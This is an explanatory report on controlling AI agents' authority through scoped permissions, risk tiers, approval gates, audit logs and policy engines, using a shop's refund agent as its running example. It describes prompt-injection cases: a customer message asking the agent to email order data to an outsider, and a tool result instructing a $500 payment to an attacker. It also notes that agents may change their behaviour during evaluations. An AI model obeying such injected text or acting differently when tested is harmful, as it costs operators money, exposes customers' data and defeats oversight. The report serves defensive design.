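# Audit Logs and Scoped Permissions for Granting AI Agents Autonomy by Risk

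## How authority is handed to an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It can search a database, change a file, send a message or pay a bill, and then use the result to choose its next step, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves the reader to act on it. An organisation that runs agents has to decide which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it must never take. The main tools for this are permissions, which limit what an agent can do, and audit logs, which keep a lasting record of who did what, when and under whose authority, so that people can check the agent's actions.

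Definitions of an agent vary. Most include some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies deploying agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in engineering terms, as a model that works on a person's behalf by calling tools in a loop. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) excludes ordinary automation, in which someone has scripted every step beforehand. None of these definitions requires full independence, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the competing criteria, notes that most AI agents do not have it.

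An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, decides whether the returns policy covers the case, issues any refund due and emails the customer. It has three tools: one reads orders, one refunds the card that paid for an order, and one sends email from the shop's support address. Anyone who knows that address can write text that the agent will read.

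### What happens in a tool call

A tool call is an agent's request for another program to do something, such as read a file or send a payment. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the steps. The shop's application sends the model the customer's message, with a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. The model replies with text or with a structured request, which might contain the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount of $40. The application reads that request, runs the refund code and sends the result back to the model. It repeats this cycle until the model stops requesting tools.

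Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own". The customer's application usually runs the code behind a tool, though Anthropic's servers run it for a few tools, such as web search. The model receives only the tool's description and the result, not the code. Without tools, it therefore cannot make a refund, although it can describe one. A refund goes through because the shop's application holds a credential, typically a secret key, that the payment provider accepts. The provider checks the key, but unless the shop has obtained a separate one for the agent, the provider cannot tell whether a clerk, a script or a language model was behind the request.

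An agent's authority comes from the people who choose its tools and supply its credentials, so a more capable model has no more authority than a weak one given the same ones. The World Economic Forum defines authority as the permissions to read, write, execute, communicate or transact. The definition also includes the authority to represent an organisation and, where the organisation explicitly grants it, to make binding commitments. The authority to represent an organisation is easy to overlook. A customer who reads "your money is on its way" in an email from a shop's agent will take it as a promise from the shop, even if the shop thinks of its email tool as harmless next to its refund tool.

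An organisation can intervene between the model's request and the application's action. The application can refuse the request or hold it until a person has reviewed it, but the technology doesn't force developers to build in either control. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them by itself. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design of that step to developers.

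Security engineers use the word principal for a person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A shop needs separate principals for its refund agent and its clerk. If the agent logs in with the clerk's account, it uses the clerk's authority, and the shop's records will attribute the agent's refunds to the clerk.

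IMDA advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and to record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. An agent receives authority by delegation, meaning that one principal lets another use some of its authority on its behalf. As a rule of thumb, IMDA says people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they hold themselves, so a clerk who may refund up to $100 should not be able to set up an agent that refunds $500. IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems handle such delegation poorly. They tend to assume one individual with a fixed set of permissions, but an agent may serve many users with different permissions or start sub-agents of its own.

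### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, set by its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without human involvement. People often say "more autonomy" when they mean more tools, which expand the action-space. If the shop removes the refund agent's email tool, the agent's action-space shrinks. Requiring a clerk to confirm every refund reduces its autonomy but leaves its action-space unchanged.

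An agent's authority and autonomy can vary independently. The World Economic Forum (2025) contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which has moderate autonomy and very little authority, with a personal assistant that reaches into several systems and handles sensitive data. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) notes that an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day in the background without supervision, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask its user what to do. IMDA's example is a software engineering agent. With a small action-space and little autonomy, it can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open one. With the same action-space and more autonomy, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything. With a large action-space and high autonomy, it can browse the web, write code and release it to users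 unaided.

IMDA assesses action-space by which systems the tools can reach and whether they can change anything there. A tool may work only inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that cannot affect other systems, or it may reach the organisation's own databases or outside services. Computer-use agents are hard to classify this way because their main tool is a whole computer with a browser, which lets them do nearly anything a person could do at the same screen. Suppose the shop replaced the refund agent's three tools with a browser logged in to the shop's administration page. The agent could still issue refunds, but it could also change prices and delete products, which nobody had decided it should do.

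Autonomy, in the view of Feng and colleagues, is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. To show this they hold the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request constant and vary only the user's role, through five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the line back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. IMDA cites Feng and colleagues for its own version, which has four degrees of human involvement:

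- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action. In the shop, a clerk would confirm each order lookup, each refund and each email.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. The refund agent would look up orders by itself and wait for a clerk before each refund.
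- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures. IMDA's examples are deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount. The clerk would see only the large refunds.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent. The first three degrees differ mainly in how many gates they have.

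The two scales match less closely than the citation suggests. At the lowest level in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user does the planning and the agent helps when asked. At IMDA's lowest degree, the agent may plan the whole job while a person approves each step. IMDA also has no equivalent of the consultant level, at which users give feedback and preferences but may have no means of taking direct control. Feng and colleagues define autonomy only by user involvement, so a refund agent that worked through a fixed checklist with no approval gates would rank near the top of their scale. It would rank lower on IMDA's, because IMDA also considers instructions and treats an agent following a detailed procedure as less autonomous than one told to use its judgement. Two organisations that both report "high autonomy" may therefore be describing quite different arrangements.

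### How a system decides who may do what

Computer scientists worked out the basic models of access control decades before AI agents existed. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a grid called the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, a context that carries certain powers, such as a user's account or a running program. Each column stands for an object that needs protection, and each cell lists what the domain may do to the object. In the shop's matrix, the refund agent's row would have "read" under the order database, "send" under the support mailbox, and a blank under the price list.

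Most cells in a real matrix are blank, so systems do not store the whole grid. They can store each column with its object, as an access control list that names everyone who may use it, or each row with its holder, as a set of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to use the object named on it. Lampson attached a "copy flag" to each permission to control whether its holder could pass it to others, because otherwise an untested subordinate program could give access away at will. Anyone whose agent starts sub-agents must likewise decide whether the agent can pass on its permissions.

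Other models cover how an organisation decides which permissions to grant. Role-based control gives permissions to whoever holds a particular job. This is convenient for an organisation like Saltzer and Schroeder's example airline, where reservation agents can make and cancel bookings, while boarding agents can also print the passenger list for their own flights. Attribute-based control, which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined for US federal agencies, tests each request against rules about the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions.

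| Model | What settles a request | The refund agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Access matrix | The cell where the requester's row meets the object's column | "Read" under orders, "issue" under refunds |
| Role-based control | The role that the requester holds | The support clerk's role, which allows refunds on any order |
| Attribute-based control | Facts about the requester, object, operation and conditions | A refund passes if the order is under 30 days old and the amount under $100 |
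| Capabilities | Possession of an unforgeable ticket | A ticket for refunding order 1042 and nothing else |

Roles are coarse because they give every clerk access to every order. The attribute rule and the ticket in the table are scoped permissions, which limit the agent to named actions, resources, amounts or times.

Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known principle, least privilege, concerns how narrow the scope should be. Every program and every user, they wrote, should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Two companion principles make least privilege workable. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access, and fail-safe defaults require it to refuse access unless someone has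 explicitly granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing by default because users soon complain about a missing permission, whereas nobody may notice if a designer forgets to forbid something.

Applying least privilege requires knowing what a job needs, which is harder when an agent does the job. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it requires and a reviewer can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues give the contrasting example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody could have known this before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions it needs change, and by then the agent has read text from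 the page that may be untrustworthy. Wiping the agent's memory and working out fresh permissions is secure, but it discards context the agent may need. The refund agent is an easier case because its job stays the same from day to day. Even so, it needs only one customer's orders to handle that customer's complaint, so a shop that gives it a standing credential for the whole database gives it far more access than it needs.

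### The confused deputy

Excess authority can cause harm even when nothing malfunctions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, which happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers using the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

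Hardy asked who or what had been at fault. The customer had no right to write to the billing file and never touched it directly. The operating system enforced its rules correctly. The code that wrote the debugging output was also correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler getting its authority from both the customer who ran it and the staff who had installed it. When the compiler asked to open a file, its request didn't indicate which authority it was using. A trusted program is a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to misuse its own authority.

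Checking file names would not have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare added a way for programs to state which authority they were using, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, with which the customer would hand over a ticket for the output file instead of its name. No customer held a ticket for the billing file, so none could have directed the compiler to it.

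The refund agent can fail in the same way. A customer quotes a stranger's order number and asks where the parcel went. The agent looks it up with a credential that covers every order, the database approves the request, and the agent emails the stranger's address to the customer. With capabilities, the shop's application would first verify the customer's identity and then give the agent tickets for only that customer's orders.

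### Prompt injection

Hardy's compiler had fixed code, so an engineer could have listed every occasion on which it opened a file. An agent's next action depends on all the text in front of the model, including text that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. Someone complaining to the shop might write that a manager has already approved a full refund, and ask the agent to email the week's orders to an outside address. The text need not come from the person the agent is talking to. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel agent program whose flight-search tool returns results containing an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to an attacker. An agent with loose permissions could make the payment.

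Security staff tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned against the comparison. Developers can stop SQL injection with queries that mark the user's input as data, which the database will then never run as a command. A language model doesn't separate data from commands in this way. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text before it, whether the shop or a customer wrote it. Training and labelling can make an attack less likely to work, but David C doubted that anyone would ever rule it out, and called the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advised designers to judge the possible harm by assuming the attacker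 had direct access to the agent's tools.

Agents can't ignore every instruction in the material they read, because much of their usefulness depends on following some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is outside text that has to change what the agent does. When a customer writes that only one of the two shirts was torn, the refund agent should halve the refund. They distinguish such text from an attack by where it came from and how large a change it makes, but current agents cannot reliably establish the source.

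David C recommends that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It works well for reading orders. The agent could look up the customer's own purchases, as the customer could, and the request for the week's orders would fail. The rule is harder to apply to refunds, which are what the shop wanted the agent for. Customers cannot issue their own refunds, so an agent held strictly to the rule could not issue any either. A ticket for a single order caps the loss at the price of that order, but a persuasive message could still get the agent to issue a refund that the returns policy forbids. Someone has to decide how much of that risk to accept and what safeguards to put between a customer's message and a refund.

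One view is that an organisation should start by sorting actions into risk tiers by likely harm, and give the agent the same autonomy for every action in a tier. A second view is that it should start with a policy engine, a program outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each tool call by fixed rules that apply regardless of what the agent has read. A third is that it should start with a complete record of what agents do, because without one it cannot trace mistakes to their source or tell whether it has set the right limits.

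## The case for granting autonomy by risk tier

The argument for starting with risk tiers is that permissions and logs both depend on a judgement of risk. Before an engineer can write a rule that blocks an action, someone has to decide that the action is too dangerous for an agent to take. Agents also produce more log records than anyone will read, so reviewers need to know which ones matter. IMDA tells organisations to prioritise monitoring high-risk activities, such as updating database records or moving money. They can only do this once they have worked out which of their activities are high-risk.

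Tiers also save human attention. IMDA considers constant human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and warns that people who must approve a stream of actions grow tired and start to trust the system too much. If the online shop made a clerk confirm everything its refund agent did, the clerk would click through hundreds of harmless order lookups and might approve a bad refund the same way. If the shop dropped confirmations altogether, nobody would stop the bad refund. Sorting actions by risk lets the shop ask the clerk to review only the refunds.

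Sorting actions into risk tiers takes little technical skill. A support manager who knows nothing about language models still knows which mistakes call for an apology and which lose the shop money. The tiers can fit on one page that the manager, an engineer and an auditor can all read and debate, which is harder with a file of access rules or a month of logs.

### Judging impact and likelihood

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood. Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026 and updated in June, lists five factors for each.

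| Factor | Bears on | Example of lower risk | Example of higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Sandboxed or internal tools only | Sending data to other companies' systems |
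| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database with a few set tools | Writing to it, or using a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Using its own judgement at every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Picking action points out of a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
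| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent that the buyer cannot see into |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents that decide together or hand work to each other |

External systems appear under both headings because an agent can leak data through them and outsiders can use them to send it a prompt injection. The refund agent faces both risks, since it reads messages from strangers and sends email to them. IMDA suggests mapping how untrusted data can move through a system, a method called taint tracing. In the shop, the map would run from the customer's message through the model to the refund and email tools.

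Some risk factors are easy to miss. An agent that handles personal data is riskier if it has a lasting memory, because it can carry the data from one session into another. An action that is easy to undo in a database may be hard to undo in practice if it has created a contract or a sale.

IMDA does not assign weights to the factors or set cut-off scores, so an organisation has to decide for itself whether an agent that only reads medical files is riskier than one that can rewrite a public web page. The list is also somewhat circular, because autonomy is one of the factors that determine risk, while the risk tier is supposed to determine autonomy. An organisation can avoid this by scoring the action first, then choosing a degree of autonomy, then asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable. IMDA ends its own risk assessment with that question, and says that some risk will always remain.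 The organisation may decide not to use an agent at all, since IMDA thinks ordinary scripted automation serves some tasks better.

### Tiers in two companies

The fullest worked example in IMDA's framework comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells agents for back-office work. Dayos replaced its own installation of ServiceNow, a product for handling IT requests, with an agent. The agent reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions:

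- **Severity of impact.** How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong?
- **Reversibility.** Can someone undo the action?
- **Feasibility of human oversight.** Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The lowest tier holds 60% of tickets, which Dayos rates as low in severity and fully reversible. They include password resets, access requests and questions about request status. The agent proposes an action, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. No engineer takes part. For every action, the agent records how it classified the ticket and how confident it was, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records "biweekly" (probably once a fortnight).

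A further 30% of tickets are moderate in severity and partly reversible, such as updates to the chart of accounts (the list of categories in a company's books) and failed connections between systems. The agent checks logs, queries the systems involved, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before it runs. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which are severe and hard to reverse: software releases to live systems, and changes to security or permissions. Dayos says it may reconsider some of these once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective.

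Dayos's question about oversight adds to IMDA's factors, which describe the harm and its causes. An engineer might be able to check one action in a minute but have no practical way to check another that is equally harmful, so an approval gate makes sense only for the first.

Reviewers audit the lowest tier after the fact, so the audits rely on mistakes still being reversible when they are found. This is plausible for a wrong answer about a ticket's status, but less so for an access request, because someone who wrongly gained access to a folder could have copied its contents long before the audit. Granting an access request also usually means changing someone's permissions, which Dayos puts in its highest tier. Dayos does not explain how it distinguishes access requests from permission changes.

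Retiring ServiceNow took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year, but neither figure measures safety. Dayos reports no error rate, and there is no comparison group, such as similar tickets that an agent handled without tiers. Dayos also has a commercial interest in the case study, since it sells the same platform from $60,000 a year, according to its press release about the study (Dayos, 2026). In a second release a month later, Dayos (2026) wrote that the agent resolves "60% of Tier 1 tickets" by itself. In the case study, Tier 1 makes up 60% of all tickets, and the agent handles every Tier 1 ticket. If both statements are accurate, the agent resolves only 36% of all tickets alone.

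MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses agents for work such as producing clinical trial protocols and reviewing documents. It sorts whole agents, where Dayos sorts types of ticket. Its scale has five levels of agency, which take account of an agent's actions and permissions, the human oversight it receives and the data it can use. An agent's level determines which of three governance routes it must go through:

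- Agents at the lower levels go through a lightweight process and move quickly.
- Agents at the middle levels go through MSD's established AI impact assessment.
- Agents at the higher levels go to enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate.

MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels of autonomy. It is building a layer that enforces policy while agents run, and will not enable higher levels until that layer is in place. By default, it also restricts agents built into other companies' software to that software, because a vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly in its own product but hardly at all across several products.

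A company could use both schemes, since MSD's levels determine how much scrutiny an agent gets before launch and Dayos's tiers determine what it may do afterwards. A single level for a whole agent would be a poor guide to how closely each of its tasks should be supervised. The refund agent's level would have to reflect its power to move money, so a shop that applied this level to everything would supervise order lookups as closely as refunds.

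MSD's account, like Dayos's, comes from the company itself and has no comparison group. MSD does not report how many agents have taken each route or what went wrong with any of them. The two accounts are reasonable evidence that companies can organise agent work by tier, but very weak evidence that this prevents more harm than another arrangement would.

### Should there be a ceiling?

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) are more cautious than IMDA. In May they published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre [ASD's ACSC] and partners, 2026) for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them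 broad or unrestricted access. They also ask organisations to consider other solutions first. If a repetitive task has little value, dropping it may be safer than handing it to an agent.

The agencies are cautious partly because they consider testing immature. They write that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing security tests, that the tests capture only part of real working conditions, and that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Until testing and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

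In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an agent much like the shop's sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at startup. An attacker who takes over the component can then use sensitive account functions and move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The danger came from what the agent could reach, so anyone who scored the task by its purpose would have wrongly rated it low-risk. For this reason, ASD's ACSC and its partners want controls that stop an agent from moving on its own from low-risk work into riskier activities.

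IMDA and the agencies agree on most of the method. Both tell organisations to consider impact, likelihood and reversibility, to give agents the least access they need, and to require a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Both prefer limits that an agent cannot override to instructions it might ignore. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. Dayos comes close to breaking this rule because its agent classifies each new ticket, although staff decided which types need an engineer. Dayos says in its May release that access controls on the tools block unauthorised calls whatever the agent's reasoning, which should limit the damage from a misclassified ticket.

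IMDA and the agencies disagree mainly over how risky a task agents should be allowed to do. IMDA asks each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and its examples include work that the agencies' advice appears to exclude. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll, which the case study describes as high-stakes. The human resources director caps the total payment before each run, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. At Bank of Singapore, agents read clients' tax submissions and other financial documents to draft memos on where their wealth came from, and human reviewers make every decision. In both cases IMDA accepts a sensitive task because of the limits around the agent, whereas the agencies would first choose a less sensitive task and then apply similar limits.

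The agencies' position is less clear-cut than their headline advice. They also recommend requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, and giving agents temporary credentials for high-impact ones. An agent that never took such actions would not need these safeguards. Perhaps the agencies have in mind later phases of deployment, or the occasional dangerous step in a routine job, but they do not say. They also do not define "low-risk", so an organisation that wants to follow their advice has to sort its work by risk first. This supports starting with tiers, even though the agencies would leave the upper ones to people.

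How much the ceiling matters depends on who deploys the agent. An electricity company has good reason to adopt it, because one wrong action could cut off power to many people and the company could not make up for that later. A strict reading would also rule out the refund agent, which sees customers' addresses and moves money. That seems too cautious for a shop that could afford to lose the price of a few orders, as long as the agent cannot expose customers' data.

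### Widening access in phases

Both sets of guidance recommend starting small. ASD's ACSC and its partners want an organisation to increase an agent's access and autonomy in steps, and to withdraw them after failures. IMDA says an organisation can widen who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. A phased rollout complements risk tiers by limiting exposure while the organisation finds out whether it has put actions in the right tiers.

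GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used all three when it introduced coding agents. It began with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems that gave access to less data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, tried out a process for connecting to approved tools, and had testers attack its safeguards.

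The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech is adding tool connections gradually, starting with the design program Figma. After the first phase, in which people had been approving too many commands, GovTech let users choose a sandbox where the agent runs some commands without asking. It also simplified the setup for connecting tools, which had been too cumbersome. GovTech reports no count of errors or incidents, so its account provides more evidence about the inconvenience of the controls than about their effect on safety.

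A phased rollout also needs a rule for when to give an agent more autonomy, and it is hard to decide how much evidence that should require. IMDA treats a change in an agent's autonomy, like a change of model, as a material change that may call for a full governance review. A shop that let its refund agent stop asking for approval just because nobody had complained for a month would be skipping that review.

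### Who answers for the agent

Someone has to decide what goes in each tier, read the audits and accept the remaining risk. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to set out legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. IMDA holds the deploying organisation and the people who oversee its agents accountable for what the agents do. It warns that responsibility can be spread too thinly, because leaders, product teams, security staff, users and outside suppliers may all have been involved with the same agent.

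PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, names a "use case owner" for a system in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. The owner confirms that the system meets a real business need and remains accountable for its responsible use and human oversight. A separate internal AI team builds and monitors the agents, technology risk staff advise on controls and access rights, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

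IMDA allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a department, which is weaker than naming a person. If the refund agent belonged to "customer service", each manager could assume another was reading the audits. The head of customer service would be a better owner. That person knows what a bad refund costs, and should have the power to lower the agent's limits or switch it off.

Financial regulators have begun to set similar expectations. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They ask financial institutions to oversee AI risks "with clear accountabilities" and to apply the guidelines in proportion to risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). To do so, an institution must first rank its risks. MAS's earlier draft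 made the board and senior management responsible for oversight, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The guidelines cover AI agents as well as other AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the expectations on oversight apply from October 2027 and those on controls over the life of an AI system from October 2028. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution remains accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for its services.

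MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, which proposes a framework for governing agents in financial services (Allen & Gledhill, 2026, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*). The paper covers how actions are authorised, when human oversight begins and what firms record about consequential decisions, according to Fintech News Singapore.

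### Tiers for the refund agent

The shop can score its agent's actions with Dayos's three questions. In Tier 1, the agent acts alone and the shop audits a sample of its actions every two weeks. In Tier 2, a clerk approves each action before it happens. In Tier 3, the agent does not act, and any legitimate request goes to a person.

| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Can a person check it first? | Tier |
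|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order for a customer whose identity the shop has verified | Little harm while the data stays inside the shop | There is nothing to undo | Yes, but it would waste the clerk's time | 1 |
| Send a standard delivery update to the address on the order | The customer gets a wrong date | Yes, with a second message | Yes, but it would waste the clerk's time | 1 |
| Send that customer an email in the agent's own words | The shop may have to keep a promise it never meant to make | Not reliably, once the customer has read it | Yes, by reading a short text | 2 |
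| Refund up to $100 within the returns policy | The shop loses up to $100 | Only if the customer pays it back | Yes, by checking one order and one amount | 2 |
| Refund more than $100, or outside the policy | The shop loses more, or makes an exception it did not intend | Only if the customer pays it back | Yes, but a manager should decide | 3 |
| Email order data to any other address | Strangers learn what customers bought and where they live | No | There is no good reason to ask | 3 |

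Small refunds are the hardest to place. Dayos's tiers treat minor mistakes as easy to undo and serious ones as hard to undo, but a wrong $40 refund is minor and hard to undo. The shop could reasonably put small refunds in Tier 1, since it can absorb the loss, or in Tier 2, since IMDA names payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval. The table puts them in Tier 2, the more cautious choice. They are also the obvious candidates to move to Tier 1 once the shop has a record of how often its clerks reject them.

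The $100 limit is the clerk's own, so larger refunds go to a manager.

The shop cannot copy the method Dayos uses for its lowest tier, where the person who raised the ticket confirms the agent's proposal. At Dayos that person is an employee, who usually wants the same outcome as the company, but a customer who asks the shop for an undeserved refund will confirm a proposal to grant it.

The order lookup belongs in Tier 1 only because the other rows restrict what the agent can do with the result. If the agent could email any address, the same lookup would be the first step of a data breach. To prevent that, the shop would need an email tool that accepts only the address on the order. Labeling the email "Tier 3" would not be enough, because a customer's message might cause the model to ignore the instruction.

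## The case for fixed permission rules outside the model

A risk tier has no effect unless something enforces it, and a model may ignore its instructions. The argument for starting with fixed rules is that a limit should hold whatever the model decides. A policy engine checks each tool call against rules that staff have written, and the application runs only the calls that pass.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why even a very reliable model is a poor substitute for fixed permission rules. If a model refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. Sending a message to a shop costs almost nothing, and someone who sent 100 messages, each with an independent 1% chance of working, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Engineers can prove what a short program will do with a refund of $101, but they cannot prove that a language model will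 always follow a policy.

A policy engine applies the same rules to a call whatever caused it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) points out in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that an engine blocks a payment to an unlisted account whether the model proposed it because of a prompt injection or a backdoor planted in training. The engine also blocks the payment if the model made an honest mistake. The shop therefore doesn't have to detect an attack to stop the payment.

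An organisation can also start with rules before it has ranked all its risks. It can refuse everything by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised, and add a permission whenever a job needs one. Someone still has to judge risk, for example when choosing a limit of $100 over $500. But an action nobody considered stays blocked until someone permits it, whereas in a system of risk tiers it may have no limit at all.

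Many organisations have written rules that nothing enforces. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files developers give to agents, which found that 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. IMDA generally prefers fixed controls to instructions, but it makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content, where a second model may work better than a rule.

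### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose a customer has asked for $40 back on order 1042. The model requests the refund tool, giving the order number and the amount. The application doesn't run the refund yet. It passes the request to the policy engine, together with facts it has established for itself, such as which customer has logged in and what time it is. ScopeGate, an engine that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for agents that handle money, then works through five steps:

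1. It refuses any tool that the policy does not list.
2. It compares restricted values, such as an account number, with a list of permitted ones.
3. It checks that the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the action must not happen twice, it requires a unique key, so that a repeated request doesn't pay the customer again.
5. It allows the call only if every check has passed, and refuses if anything goes wrong along the way.

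No language model takes part in the decision, which makes the engine predictable but not necessarily correct. An early version of ScopeGate rejected any amount greater than the ceiling, but it let through the special value "not a number" (NaN), which computers never treat as greater than anything. Mellafe Zuvic found the fault by testing deliberately awkward inputs and rewrote the check.

ScopeGate can only allow or deny a call, but other engines can also ask a person. IMDA describes how CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, controls outside tools through allow, ask and deny rules. In the shop, an "ask" rule creates an approval gate, where the engine holds the $40 refund and shows a clerk the order and the amount. If the clerk agrees, the application should run the exact call the clerk saw, because a new request from the model might contain a different amount.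 If no clerk can be reached, IMDA advises denying the call. After a denial, the application tells the model why, and the agent can try another way or hand the customer to a person.

A saved approval can let through a command the developer didn't intend to allow. CodeBuddy lets developers permanently approve a type of command, such as one that downloads a page of documentation. A later command may begin the same way but then write an unexpected file to the disk. Tencent therefore monitors for suspicious additions and asks again, even if the developer has approved the pattern.

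### The refund agent's policy

The shop can turn its tiers into five rules. The engine checks any time limit in the table against the shop's clock and takes order details from the shop's database. If it used a purchase date supplied by the model, a persuasive message could cause the model to supply a false one.

| Tool call | Values the engine checks | Time limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | The order belongs to the customer whose identity the shop has verified | 30 minutes after verification | Allow |
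| Email a standard delivery update | The recipient is the address on that order | 30 minutes after verification | Allow |
| Email any other text | The recipient is the address on that order | 30 minutes after verification | Ask a clerk |
| Issue a refund | The order is the customer's own, the amount is no more than the unrefunded price, and the customer's refunds over 30 days total $100 or less | The order is under 30 days old | Ask a clerk |
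| Anything else | None | None | Deny |

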